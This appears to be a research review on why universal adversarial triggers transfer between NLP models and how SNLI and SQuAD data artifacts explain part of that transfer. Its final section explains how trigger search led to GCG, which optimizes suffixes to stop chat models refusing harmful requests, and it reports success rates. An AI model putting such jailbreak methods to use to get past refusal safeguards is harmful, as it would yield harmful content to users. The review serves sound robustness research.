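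The evidence from triggers is consistent with this but less clear. The SNLI triggers of Wallace and colleagues lost little or none of their effect when the target used ELMo, while the sentiment triggers of Singla and colleagues lost about a third. Switching to ELMo also brings other changes, so the new embedding may explain only part of that loss.

SNLI models may also be too easy to attack for the task to show how much a new embedding weakens transfer. Without using gradients, Song and colleagues tried 256 random three-word sequences on ESIM and kept the most damaging one. It cut accuracy from 90% to 0.4% on entailment pairs and from 87% to 17% on neutral pairs. If a random search can do this, many different words must cause the same failure, and a trigger doesn't need to fit the target model closely. Contradiction pairs were much harder to attack, and accuracy on them was still 61% with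 the best random sequence.

### Architecture

In the cleanest test of architecture with real triggers, Singla and colleagues moved single words from ESIM to DA, with GloVe vectors in both models. The seven different words they list for entailment pairs cut accuracy by an average of 91 points on ESIM and 84 on DA. The seven for neutral pairs cut it by an average of 74 points on ESIM and 53 on DA. One word, "orangutan", accounts for much of the neutral gap, and without it DA's average drop is 60 points. Changing the architecture therefore weakened the triggers relatively little on average.

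Yuan and colleagues also found moderate losses. Texts that fooled one LSTM on the news task fooled other LSTMs 45% of the time, bidirectional LSTMs 39% and convolutional networks 35%.

Song and colleagues compared an LSTM with BERT. Their triggers look more natural than the 2019 triggers because a text generator trained on ordinary English produces the phrases, and the search adjusts the generator's input instead of swapping tokens. They also moved triggers between LSTMs trained on SST and on IMDB, another collection of film reviews. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the target model lost.

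| Trigger made on | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | 13.9 | 51.2 |
| BERT, SST | LSTM, SST | 41.3 | 25.3 |
| LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 |
| LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | 33.7 | 30.1 |

On the SST-trained LSTM, the natural triggers lowered accuracy by 46 to 63 points on positive reviews and 63 to 74 points on negative ones, depending on whether they had three, five or eight words. The paper doesn't give the length of the transferred triggers, or how much the triggers made on BERT and on the IMDB-trained LSTM lowered accuracy on the models they were made on. On BERT, the SST-trained LSTM's trigger for negative reviews kept roughly 70% to 80% of its effect, while its trigger for positive reviews kept less than a third.

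Both results come from the same two models, so the difference between the models can't by itself explain why one trigger transferred so much better than the other. BERT differs from the LSTM in tokenizer and pretraining as well as architecture, though Song and colleagues label this a test of architecture.

The accuracy drops on BERT were also not compared with drops from random phrases. On the LSTM, the most damaging of 256 random phrases from the text generator, chosen without gradients, cut accuracy by 35 to 46 points on positive reviews and 16 to 43 on negative ones. Some of BERT's 14-point loss on positive reviews might therefore have occurred with any added phrase.

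### Tokenizer

In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, transfer weakened most between models that read text in different units, such as words and characters. On the news task, texts altered to fool word-based models fooled character-based models about 22% of the time and other word-based models 39% to 50% of the time. Texts altered to fool character-based models fooled word-based models 23% to 26% of the time and other character-based models 39% of the time.

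One of their examples suggests a reason. They replaced the word "storage" in a headline with each of eight synonyms and measured how twelve word-based models responded. For each model, five of the synonyms, including "entrepot" and "warehousing", had exactly the same effect, probably because all five were "unknown" words to these models. The character-based models responded differently to each synonym, so an attack that works by turning a known word into an unknown one cannot work that way on them. The same should be true of triggers made of rare words.

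This result is mainly about words versus characters. Only BERT and its relatives use sub-word tokens, and no other model in the pool differs from them only in tokenization. Models that read both words and characters always came with pretrained ELMo embeddings, so part of the comparison mixes the effect of the input units with that of the embeddings. Modern language models mostly differ in which sub-word fragments they use, and the ranking gives no estimate of how much that difference weakens transfer.

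### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretrained models were harder to fool in the same data. On the news task, texts altered to fool LSTMs also fooled BERT-family models 19% of the time, while transfer in the other direction succeeded 36% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT bases its answer on more of the words in a text, so changing a few of them matters less. Within the BERT family, models with more pretraining data were also harder to fool. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the BERT models also differ from the LSTMs in architecture and tokenizer.

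Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, studied whether triggers found on a pretrained model still work after that model is trained for a task. Using only plain text, they searched for triggers that made RoBERTa-large worse at guessing hidden words. They then tested these triggers on classifiers built from the same model by prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns classification into filling a blank (as in "It was a ___ movie") and trains the whole model on a few labelled examples. The classifiers covered six tasks, including fake news and hate speech detection.

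An attack counted as a success if any of three triggers changed a correct answer. Averaged over the tasks, the best set of five-token triggers succeeded on 50% of texts, compared with 18% for random five-word sequences. The search had no labels and no access to the finished classifiers, so the vulnerability must have come from pretraining and survived fine-tuning. The results varied widely with the wording of the blank-filling template, and the triggers were weaker against classifiers trained on more labelled examples.

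With conventional fine-tuning, which adds a new output layer and trains it together with the model, the weakness almost disappeared. Five-token triggers succeeded on 9% of texts and random words on 7%. Xu and colleagues found that conventional fine-tuning greatly changed the vector from which the classifier computes its answer, whereas adding a trigger barely changed it. The comparison is not exact, because they had to give the search a different goal for these models, but it suggests that triggers keep working better after further training when that training leaves the model doing much the same thing as before.

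Xu and colleagues also tested the RoBERTa triggers on classifiers built from BERT-large, a model of similar size and design with a different tokenizer and less pretraining text. The five-token triggers fell from 50% to 41%, while the best set of three-token triggers rose slightly from 36% to 39%. The longer triggers therefore lost most of their advantage in transfer, perhaps because the extra tokens had fitted features specific to RoBERTa. They did not test random words on the BERT classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the 41% is due to the triggers.

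The paper traces many of these triggers to fragments of web pages, such as button labels, left in RoBERTa's pretraining text. BERT's pretraining text came from Wikipedia and books, where such fragments should be rarer, so it is somewhat surprising that the triggers transferred at all.

### Training set

Only the IMDB experiment by Song and colleagues changes the training set without changing the architecture. The SST triggers lowered the IMDB-trained LSTM's accuracy by 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. These drops are roughly half as large as those such triggers cause in the source model on positive reviews, and a quarter as large on negative ones. In the other direction, the IMDB triggers lowered the SST-trained LSTM's accuracy by 30 to 34 points.

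Changing the dataset also changes the input length, because IMDB contains whole reviews and SST contains single sentences. A short trigger therefore makes up a smaller part of an IMDB input, which might explain why triggers lost more effectiveness going from SST to IMDB than in the other direction. Both datasets are about films and use the same two labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well triggers would transfer to a different subject or task.

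### Do harmless prompts lose accuracy too?

Poor transfer could be specific to attacks, which exploit weaknesses that another model may lack. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested the transfer of prompts meant to help a model instead. They used AutoPrompt, a search method derived from the 2019 trigger search, to find five-token prompts that lead a language model to complete a fact, such as a person's place of birth. They made prompts for 41 kinds of fact on each of 15 models and tested them on the others. They kept only facts whose answers were in every model's vocabulary, so differences in how models tokenize the answer can't explain the results.

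The table compares, in percent, the target model's accuracy with prompts made on another model to its accuracy with prompts made on the target itself. T5 processes a whole text and then generates an output, and DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

| Prompts made on | Tested on | Borrowed prompts | Target's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 47.0 | 49.5 |
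| BERT-base | DistilBERT | 15.8 | 29.8 |
| T5-large | T5-small | 11.9 | 31.4 |
| BERT-base | T5-large | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| T5-large | BERT-base | 20.8 | 50.1 |
| BERT-base | GPT-2 large | 18.0 | 12.9 |

Most prompts optimized to help one model do worse on another than that model's own optimized prompts, so poor transfer is not limited to attacks. It seems to come from fitting tokens to one model, whether to help it or to make it fail. BERT-base was 20.8% accurate with T5-large's prompts, compared with 34.8% for hand-written prompts and 26.9% for always guessing the most common answer for each kind of fact. But BERT-base's prompts worked better on T5-large than hand-written ones did. GPT-2 large did better with BERT-base's prompts than with its own, probably because the prompt search worked poorly on the GPT-2 models.

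Rakotonirina and colleagues' results complicate Yuan and colleagues' finding that capacity matters least. Prompts generally transferred better between sizes of the same model than between model types. But moving prompts from T5-large to T5-small lowered performance by nearly 20 points, twice the loss when moving from BERT-base to T5-large. Yuan and colleagues varied capacity by adding a few layers to small networks, whereas T5-large has 770 million parameters and T5-small has 60 million. Prompts made on larger models also tended to lose more when moved (a correlation of 0.6), and Rakotonirina and colleagues could not explain why.

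They also tested whether differences in tokenization weaken transfer. A search can join fragments into strings that are not words, and another tokenizer may split those strings differently. When BERT-base proposed the prompt tokens and T5-large selected among them, the share of real English words rose from 82% to 86%. Average accuracy on the other 13 models rose from 24.7% to 27.4%, compared with 30.7% when those models used their own prompts. When GPT-2 medium selected the tokens instead, the share of real words rose to 89%, but accuracy barely improved. Using more real words may therefore help a prompt transfer, but it isn't enough on its own.

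### Comparing the factors

The table lists the main results. "Points" are percentage points. The studies measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Factor | Study | Size of effect | Confounds and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Yuan and colleagues | 9–11 points below base rate (greedy), 1.5 (genetic) | Input-specific attacks |
| Embedding | Wallace and colleagues | Little or no loss from GloVe to ELMo on SNLI | Input units and pretraining also change |
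| Architecture | Yuan and colleagues | 15–20 points below base rate (greedy), 2 (genetic) | Input-specific attacks |
| Architecture | Singla and colleagues | Average drop goes from 91 to 84 points (entailment) and from 74 to 53 (neutral) | Seven words per class |
| Architecture | Song and colleagues | Accuracy drops 14–51 points from LSTM to BERT | Tokenizer and pretraining also change; no random control |
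| Tokenizer | Yuan and colleagues | 29 points below base rate (greedy), 3–5 (genetic) | Input-specific attacks; mostly words versus characters |
| Pretraining | Xu and colleagues | Success goes from 50% to 41% from RoBERTa to BERT | Tokenizer also changes; no random control on BERT |
| Conventional fine-tuning | Xu and colleagues | Success of 9%, against 7% for random words | Search had a different goal |
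| Training set | Song and colleagues | Accuracy drops 18–29 points from SST to IMDB, 30–34 in reverse | Review length also changes |
| Size | Yuan and colleagues | 5–7 points below base rate (greedy), 1 (genetic) | Input-specific attacks; small networks |
| Size | Rakotonirina and colleagues | Loss of 2.5 points (BERT-base to BERT-large) to 20 (T5-large to T5-small) | Harmless prompts |

The evidence supports a ranking only for synonym attacks, where tokenization matters most, followed by architecture, embedding and capacity. This ranking is a reasonable first guess for triggers, especially those made of rare words, but no study here has tested it on them. It omits pretraining and the training set because Yuan and colleagues did not vary either separately.

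The results from Song and colleagues show how hard it would be to include the training set in a ranking of these differences. For positive reviews, the LSTM's triggers did 14 points of damage to BERT and 29 to the IMDB-trained LSTM. For negative reviews, they did 51 points of damage to BERT and 18 to the IMDB-trained LSTM. With so few triggers, the choice of trigger can matter as much as the difference between the models, so a ranking would require many triggers for each pair of models.

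## Do patterns in shared training data explain transfer?

In the 2019 experiments, the source and target models for each task learned from the same dataset, which may explain why triggers worked on both. If so, models trained on the same dataset learn the same correlations between words and labels, and triggers work because they contain words that correlate strongly with labels. A trigger found on one model should then work on any other model trained on that dataset, whatever its embedding or architecture.

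Such a correlation is a data artifact if it comes from how people built the dataset. The best-documented artifacts are in SNLI, the dataset on which triggers transferred most completely.

### How SNLI acquired its artifacts

A hypothesis on its own should not reveal whether it follows from a premise. Two studies tested this by training classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a classifier that looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 69.0% with an LSTM.

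Gururangan and colleagues attribute this to habits that crowd workers adopted to write captions quickly. For an entailed caption, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a purpose or an adjective. For a contradiction, they negated something, described the people as asleep or replaced dogs with cats. Poliak and colleagues found "nobody" 52 times in the hypotheses they counted, always in a contradiction. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example about two dogs in a field gives a caption about animals outdoors as its entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly associated with that label.

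Each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction appears in only 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses, so a classifier that reaches 67% accuracy must be using many different cues.

Models given both sentences also seem to use these cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that fastText had classified correctly without the premise and those it had not. DA was 92.4% accurate on the first group and 69.4% on the second, and ESIM 92.6% and 71.3%. Both architectures did worse on the same examples, so they had probably learned many of the same correlations. But both were still about twice as accurate as guessing on the second group, so they must also use the premise.

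Theory gives some reason to expect different models to learn the same correlations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of data, that kernel methods that generalize well must rely on such correlations. These methods predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. The proof does not directly cover the neural networks in the trigger experiments.

### Measuring how closely a word goes with a label

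Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the probability that a word picked at random from the hypotheses is $w$ and has the label $c$. The other two terms are the overall probabilities of $w$ and $c$.

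Suppose the hypotheses contain 300,000 words, 100,000 under each label, and one word occurs 1,000 times, 900 of them in contradictions. Then $p(w, c)$ is 900/300,000, or 0.003. If the word and the label were independent, it would be 1,000/300,000 × 1/3, or about 0.0011. The actual probability is 2.7 times as high, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 2.7, or 0.99. A word spread evenly over the labels would have a PMI of 0.

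PMI favours rare words. Ten occurrences are weak evidence, but a word that occurs only ten times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of 1.10, the highest possible in this example. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of every word under every label, and Wallace and colleagues later did the same. The table shows the effect on three invented words.

| Word | Occurrences in contradictions | All occurrences | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
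|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, mostly in contradictions | 900 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Rare, only in contradictions | 10 | 10 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Common, evenly spread | 300 | 900 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### Do triggers consist of artifact words?

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their PMI with each label, then looked up the ranks of 30 trigger words, ten for each label the triggers were meant to produce. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. A percentile of 100 in the table means the strongest association with the label.

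| Label the trigger should produce | Words above the 95th percentile | Exceptions, with percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | None |
| Neutral | 8 of 10 | "underpaid" (75.24), "adoptive" (27.23) |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | "calories" (84.84), "abilities" (69.45), "exert" (60.13), "environments" (30.84), "conspicuous" (22.10) |

Words picked at random would average about the 50th percentile, so 23 of 30 above the 95th is strong evidence that the search finds artifact words. Five of the seven exceptions are words meant to produce entailment, which triggers rarely do. The search may have returned words like "conspicuous" because no word worked well, in which case they are weak evidence about how successful triggers work. "Adoptive" is harder to dismiss, but the paper doesn't report how much it lowered accuracy. Low percentiles are also hard to interpret for rare words, because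 adding 100 to every count brings their PMI close to zero, where a few occurrences can change their rank a lot.

Singla and colleagues found further evidence that SNLI triggers depend on the hypothesis alone. One version of their search on ESIM used only artificial hypotheses, with no premises, and returned "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats". Each word cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.7% or less on both ESIM and DA, about as much as words from searches that included premises. The words also fit the account of how workers wrote contradictions, since many of the photographs show dogs.

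### Do artifact words work as triggers?

If correlations in the data make triggers work, it should be possible to find triggers by counting words, without a model. Wallace and colleagues tested this by adding single words with a high PMI for contradiction to the start of hypotheses in entailment pairs. DA normally classifies 89.46% of those pairs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The best optimized words lowered accuracy only slightly more.

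"Tv" and "naked" are more convincing examples than "no", because a careful reader might take "no" at the start of a sentence as a real negation. Wallace and colleagues report this test only for DA, but Singla and colleagues also found "no" through ESIM, where it cut accuracy to 0.1%. A word that anyone could find by counting therefore works on two architectures. For entailment pairs in SNLI, this is the best evidence that the data explains transfer, because the attacker doesn't need a source model.

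Choosing trigger words by counting worked much less well in a study of contracts. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to detect unfair clauses in terms of service. Inserting the eight words with the highest PMI for "fair" lowered accuracy on unfair clauses only from 80% to about 76%. Eight words chosen by a version of PMI that gives more weight to common words lowered it to about 60%, while an optimized eight-token trigger lowered it to 16.9%. Legal experts labelled clauses from real contracts for this dataset, so it probably contains fewer of the obvious cues that SNLI's crowd workers produced. The study did not test transfer.

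If shared training data explains transfer, SNLI triggers should also work on newer kinds of model trained on SNLI. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, tested this on ELECTRA-small, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT. They searched for single-word triggers using ESIM with GloVe vectors and compared them with random words from SNLI's vocabulary. The table gives ELECTRA's accuracy in percent.

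| True label | No added word | Random words | Triggers from ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23 | 71.20 | 25.78 |
| Neutral | 86.70 | 83.98 | 25.76 |
| Contradiction | 91.06 | 91.57 | 83.63 |

The triggers transferred to ELECTRA, which has a different architecture, tokenizer and pretraining, and they lowered accuracy far more than random words did on entailment and neutral pairs. But ELECTRA still classified a quarter of the entailment pairs correctly, whereas the strongest words in the earlier studies reduced ESIM's accuracy to less than 2%. The triggers probably lost some of their effect on ELECTRA, though Verma and Agarwal don't report how well their own triggers worked on ESIM.

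Shared data also can't explain why some words transfer much better than others between models trained on it. "Whatsoever", for example, hurt ESIM's performance far more than DA's. Both models learned from the same examples, so they must have weighted the evidence in them differently.

### Why few triggers produce "entailment"

Some words in SNLI are associated with entailment; "least", for instance, is at the 99.99th percentile for this association. But triggers seldom make a model label a neutral or contradiction pair as entailment, so a strong correlation between a word and a label is not always enough to make the word an effective trigger.

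Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict "entailment" mainly when the two sentences share many words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had already found this tendency in models trained on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with text from more genres. Among MultiNLI training examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, 2,158 are labelled entailment and 261 are not. McCoy and colleagues wrote test pairs with the same overlap in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four models, including DA, ESIM and BERT, mostly scored below 10% on such pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

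SNLI has a similar pattern. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of its entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger can't create this overlap because it is the same for every premise, and it reduces the overlap unless the added word appears in the premise. The reduced overlap may also explain why random words lowered ELECTRA's score by 19 points on entailment pairs but only 3 on neutral pairs and not at all on contradictions.

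Overlap doesn't explain why contradiction pairs are also hard to flip to neutral. With "championship" in front of the hypothesis, DA labels 98% of entailment pairs as neutral. But "joyously", which has a similarly strong association with "neutral", raises the share of contradiction pairs labelled neutral only from 10% to 29%. Verma and Agarwal suggest that contradictory hypotheses often contain words that themselves signal contradiction, which the trigger has to outweigh. They point out that the five most common such words occur 312 times in contradiction examples, compared with 128 times in neutral examples and 57 in entailment examples.

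If this explanation depends on a few well-known words, it can only be part of the answer. The five words with the highest PMI for contradiction appear in at most about 6% of contradictory hypotheses, but the models in the 2019 study still classified most contradictions correctly with a trigger. Rarer giveaway words may protect many of the other contradictions, or the models may detect a real conflict with the premise. Testing triggers on the contradictions that fastText misclassified without the premise could help distinguish these explanations. If giveaway words protect contradictions, triggers should change the models' predictions more often on those pairs.

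### Question answering needs more than word associations

SQuAD has no fixed labels, so Wallace and colleagues adapted PMI to it. They took the four tokens before and after each correct answer and measured how strongly each token was associated with the question type. Some trigger words fit the data explanation well. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question, and "where" has the highest after the answer to a "where" question. Other trigger words don't fit, such as "how", which is part of the "who" trigger but never appears within four tokens before the answer to a "who" question.

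PMI also gives only a rough idea of which tokens transfer. Removing "known", a semicolon and a colon made the "why" trigger much more effective on the ELMo model. "Known" and the colon have very low PMI, at the 1st and 5th percentiles, which suggests they were overfitted to BiDAF. But the semicolon is at the 96th percentile, and the shortened trigger kept two words that never occur in that position in the data.

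To test word associations directly, Wallace and colleagues built triggers by choosing words at random from the ten with the highest PMI and placing them around the planted answer. They made 20 triggers for each question type and reported the best. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the planted answer alone, the PMI-built trigger and the trigger optimized on two copies of BiDAF, in that order.

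| Question type | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 / 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.2 / 0.0 / 14.2 | 12.9 / 0.0 / 49.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 20.6 |
| Who | 13.8 / 25.5 / 34.4 | 14.5 / 19.2 / 28.9 | 1.0 / 0.5 / 7.3 | 10.4 / 32.5 / 33.5 |
| When | 28.6 / 29.1 / 39.4 | 19.2 / 19.9 / 25.1 | 26.5 / 32.3 / 24.8 | 7.7 / 12.1 / 18.4 |
| Where | 16.9 / 19.9 / 42.9 | 5.4 / 16.1 / 14.4 | 0.6 / 21.5 / 30.7 | 0.2 / 8.2 / 8.4 |

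Wallace and colleagues describe the PMI-built triggers as slightly better than the planted answer alone and conclude that basic word associations can't fully explain SQuAD triggers. The "why" results support this conclusion, since the PMI-built trigger never worked. The other three question types support it less on the target models. The PMI-built "who" trigger succeeded on 32.5% of questions on the character model, against 33.5% for the optimized trigger, and the PMI-built triggers beat the optimized ones for "when" on the ELMo model and "where" on QANet.

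Averaged over "who", "when" and "where" questions, the success rate on the three target models was 9.5% with the planted answer alone, 18.0% with PMI words added and 21.3% with optimized words. On BiDAF, the source model, the averages were 19.8%, 24.8% and 38.9%. PMI words therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the optimized triggers' gain on the targets, but only about a quarter of it on BiDAF. This is consistent with much of the transfer coming from the data and much of the search's added gain being specific to BiDAF. Including "why" questions lowers PMI's share of the gain to about a third on the targets and a sixth on BiDAF.

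The comparison favours the PMI-built triggers, however, because Wallace and colleagues picked the best of 20 by its average success on five models, three of which were the targets. The optimized triggers were not selected this way. A typical PMI-built trigger would do worse, but the paper gives no average for the other 19, so it is unclear how much of the 18.0% comes from this selection.

PMI ignores word order, which probably explains some of the failure on "why" questions. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the planted answer in the optimized triggers, average success on BiDAF fell from 31.6% to 1.7% for "why" questions but only by 7 to 18 points for the other types. In the optimized "why" trigger, only a colon separates "because" from the planted answer, while the PMI-built trigger has five other words between them.

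Another part of the explanation is question-type matching, where a model picks a phrase because it is the right kind of answer for the question word. For example, it might answer any "when" question with the most prominent date. Wallace and colleagues tested BiDAF by reducing every question to its question word and adding the triggers to the passages. BiDAF then returned the planted answer to 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of "why" questions. The triggers had succeeded less than half the time with the full questions, so the rest of the question often helps BiDAF find the correct text in the passage.

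Models may learn to match answers to question types from the training data. If most passages in SQuAD contain only one or two dates, a model can often answer a "when" question correctly by finding a date. SQuAD triggers could then transfer because the models learned this pattern from shared data, even though it is not a correlation between particular words and answers. But Wallace and colleagues report the test with shortened questions only for BiDAF, so it doesn't show whether QANet or the ELMo model relies on question types to the same degree.

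### Separating the data from the model

Most of this evidence comes from models that share a dataset, so it is hard to tell whether the data or another feature the models share causes transfer. A cleaner experiment would use two versions of one dataset, with a chosen word appearing mostly with the contradiction label in one and mostly with the neutral label in the other. Researchers would train two architectures on each version and search for triggers on one of the four models. If the data explains transfer, the triggers should work on the other architecture trained on the same version, but fail or produce a different label on the same architecture trained on the other version. If architecture matters more, the opposite should happen.

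Several recent experiments plant a correlation in training data and test whether a model learns it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative review did. The model learned to predict positive sentiment whenever the word "ambiance" appeared. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) altered multiple-choice training questions so that the correct answer was option C 75% of the time. The trained model chose C in about 70% of its wrong answers, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original questions. Changing the data is clearly enough to create a cue that works across many inputs. These experiments support the claim that models learn correlations from data, but they planted cues instead of searching for triggers and did not measure transfer.

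Retraining can also weaken a model's reliance on a pattern. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to MultiNLI, about 8% of its original size, and retrained all four models. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of these examples. Most of the models then did very well on new test pairs of the same kinds, but DA still failed where the answer depended on word order, which its design ignores. The models' original failures therefore came largely from the data, but architecture limited what better data could fix. Architecture also mattered before retraining, when a model given each sentence's grammatical structure did better than DA and ESIM on some of the pairs.

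Verma and Agarwal applied similar reasoning to triggers. They fine-tuned ELECTRA on 6,000 more correctly labeled SNLI examples, half of which had a trigger before the hypothesis. Accuracy on entailment pairs with triggers rose from 25.78% to 90.13%, while accuracy without triggers fell by only about a point. They take such a recovery as a sign that the dataset was at fault, since the same model could learn to do better. But they seem to have used the same trigger words for fine-tuning and testing, so ELECTRA may have learned only to ignore those words while still relying on SNLI's other artifacts. A new search for triggers on the fine-tuned model would show whether it was still vulnerable.

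Some inference datasets have fewer artifacts than SNLI. Poliak and colleagues tested classifiers that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on four of them the classifiers did no better than always choosing the most common label. Like SNLI, one of the four uses photo captions, but its creators paired existing captions and asked people to judge the pairs instead of writing new captions. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) also reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on its dataset, which was collected to be difficult for existing models. If artifacts are the main cause of SNLI triggers, single-word triggers should be much weaker on models trained on these datasets.

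Removing artifacts from an existing dataset is harder. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction with the word "no" would leave the word in neutral and entailment examples, making it a cue for those labels instead. A model trained on the filtered data could still have a trigger, but with a different effect. The researchers suggest balancing such words across labels.

PMI also misses patterns that don't depend on single words, such as overlap. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a broader search. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that involve words, structure or the relation between parts of a text. Each proposal includes a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern. Researchers can then edit texts to test whether a classifier uses that pattern. This method could help show whether triggers with low PMI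 depend on more complicated patterns in the data.

None of these methods is easy to apply to a commercial language model. When developers do not release their training data, outside researchers cannot count the words in it or retrain the model on an altered copy. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on accidental links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because the researchers could not confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2, the instruction dataset where they had found the links.

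## How did trigger search lead to suffixes that transfer to proprietary language models?

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers on models trained on the same datasets as the source models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues tried optimized token sequences on commercial chat models whose training data is not public. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), builds on AutoPrompt, which researchers had developed from Wallace and colleagues' search to study models rather than attack them.

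### AutoPrompt: triggers that elicit correct answers

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used trigger search to find out what models had already learned in pretraining. It turned each task into filling in a blank. For sentiment analysis, the input is a review followed by a few trigger tokens and a blank. The model's probabilities for words associated with each label determine the prediction. The same trigger tokens follow every review, and the search chooses them to make the correct label more probable.

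With these tokens, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 91.4% of test reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank without fine-tuning, compared with 85.2% with a hand-written prompt. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. The tokens were mostly gibberish, like many of the 2019 triggers.

The search itself barely changed from 2019. It still works on one position at a time, though it ranks and tests candidates on different batches of examples.

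When Wallace and colleagues attacked a classifier, they wanted the same wrong label for every input. AutoPrompt also adds the same tokens to every input, but those tokens are chosen to produce the right answer for each one. A fixed sequence can therefore steer a model towards outputs that depend on the rest of the text. An attack on a chat model needs this too, because each request calls for a different reply.

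Shin and colleagues doubted that one phrasing would suit every model, and they searched for separate prompts for BERT and RoBERTa. Tests by Rakotonirina and colleagues confirmed that most such prompts lose accuracy on other models. They also found that using a second model in the search can make transfer worse. Prompts built from tokens that T5-large proposed and GPT-2 medium selected averaged 16.0% accuracy across 15 models, compared with 18.9% for prompts from T5-large alone.

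A few months before GCG, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, searched for short prompts that make the open model GPT-2 produce particular toxic phrases. They improved the ranking of candidate tokens by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one. They then gave 100 of the prompts to the proprietary model GPT-3, which was available only through a text interface. GPT-3 produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and toxic text for 20%.

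Zou and colleagues summarize this result as roughly half of the prompts transferring, but that figure requires a match on only the first of two target tokens. The 20% figure is closer to an attack success rate. The prompts were also not universal, since each was a complete input with its own target phrase.

### GCG: an affirmative opening as the target

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Zou and colleagues searched for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that would stop the model refusing when placed after the unchanged request. Their target was a response that opens by agreeing and restating the request, because they reasoned that a model that starts this way will probably go on to answer. They didn't target a specific harmful answer because a request can have many possible answers, and each answer fits only one request.

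Restating the request matters because a search aimed only at the word "Sure" could succeed by changing the subject. For example, a suffix telling the model to ignore the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

In the notation used for the 2019 triggers, the search solves

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_m(x_j; a), \qquad \mathcal{L}_m(x; a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p_m\big(y_i \mid x, a, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big)$$

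Here $x_j$ is a training request, $a$ is the suffix, and $y_1$ to $y_H$ are the tokens of the affirmative opening for that request. $p_m$ is the probability that source model $m$ assigns to each of these tokens in turn. Summing over requests favours a universal suffix, as averaging over inputs did in 2019. Summing over models is ensemble optimization, which the 2019 study also tested.

A trigger search against refusal can use any tokens, because no suffix makes it correct for a chat model to answer a harmful request. A search against a sentiment classifier is more restricted, since adding sentiment words can change a review's correct label. Zou and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains why nobody had built such an attack earlier. Most research on text attacks concerned classifiers, and fooling a classifier with gibberish did not seem to prove much.

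GCG also draws its candidate replacements from all positions in the suffix and makes the single best swap, while AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests replacements only there. Both methods test the same number of candidates at each step. Zou and colleagues call the change "seemingly minor", but it made a large difference in some of their tests. The table gives success rates in percent when the source model was also the target.

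| Model | Search | Forcing an exact harmful string | One suffix on 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 84 |

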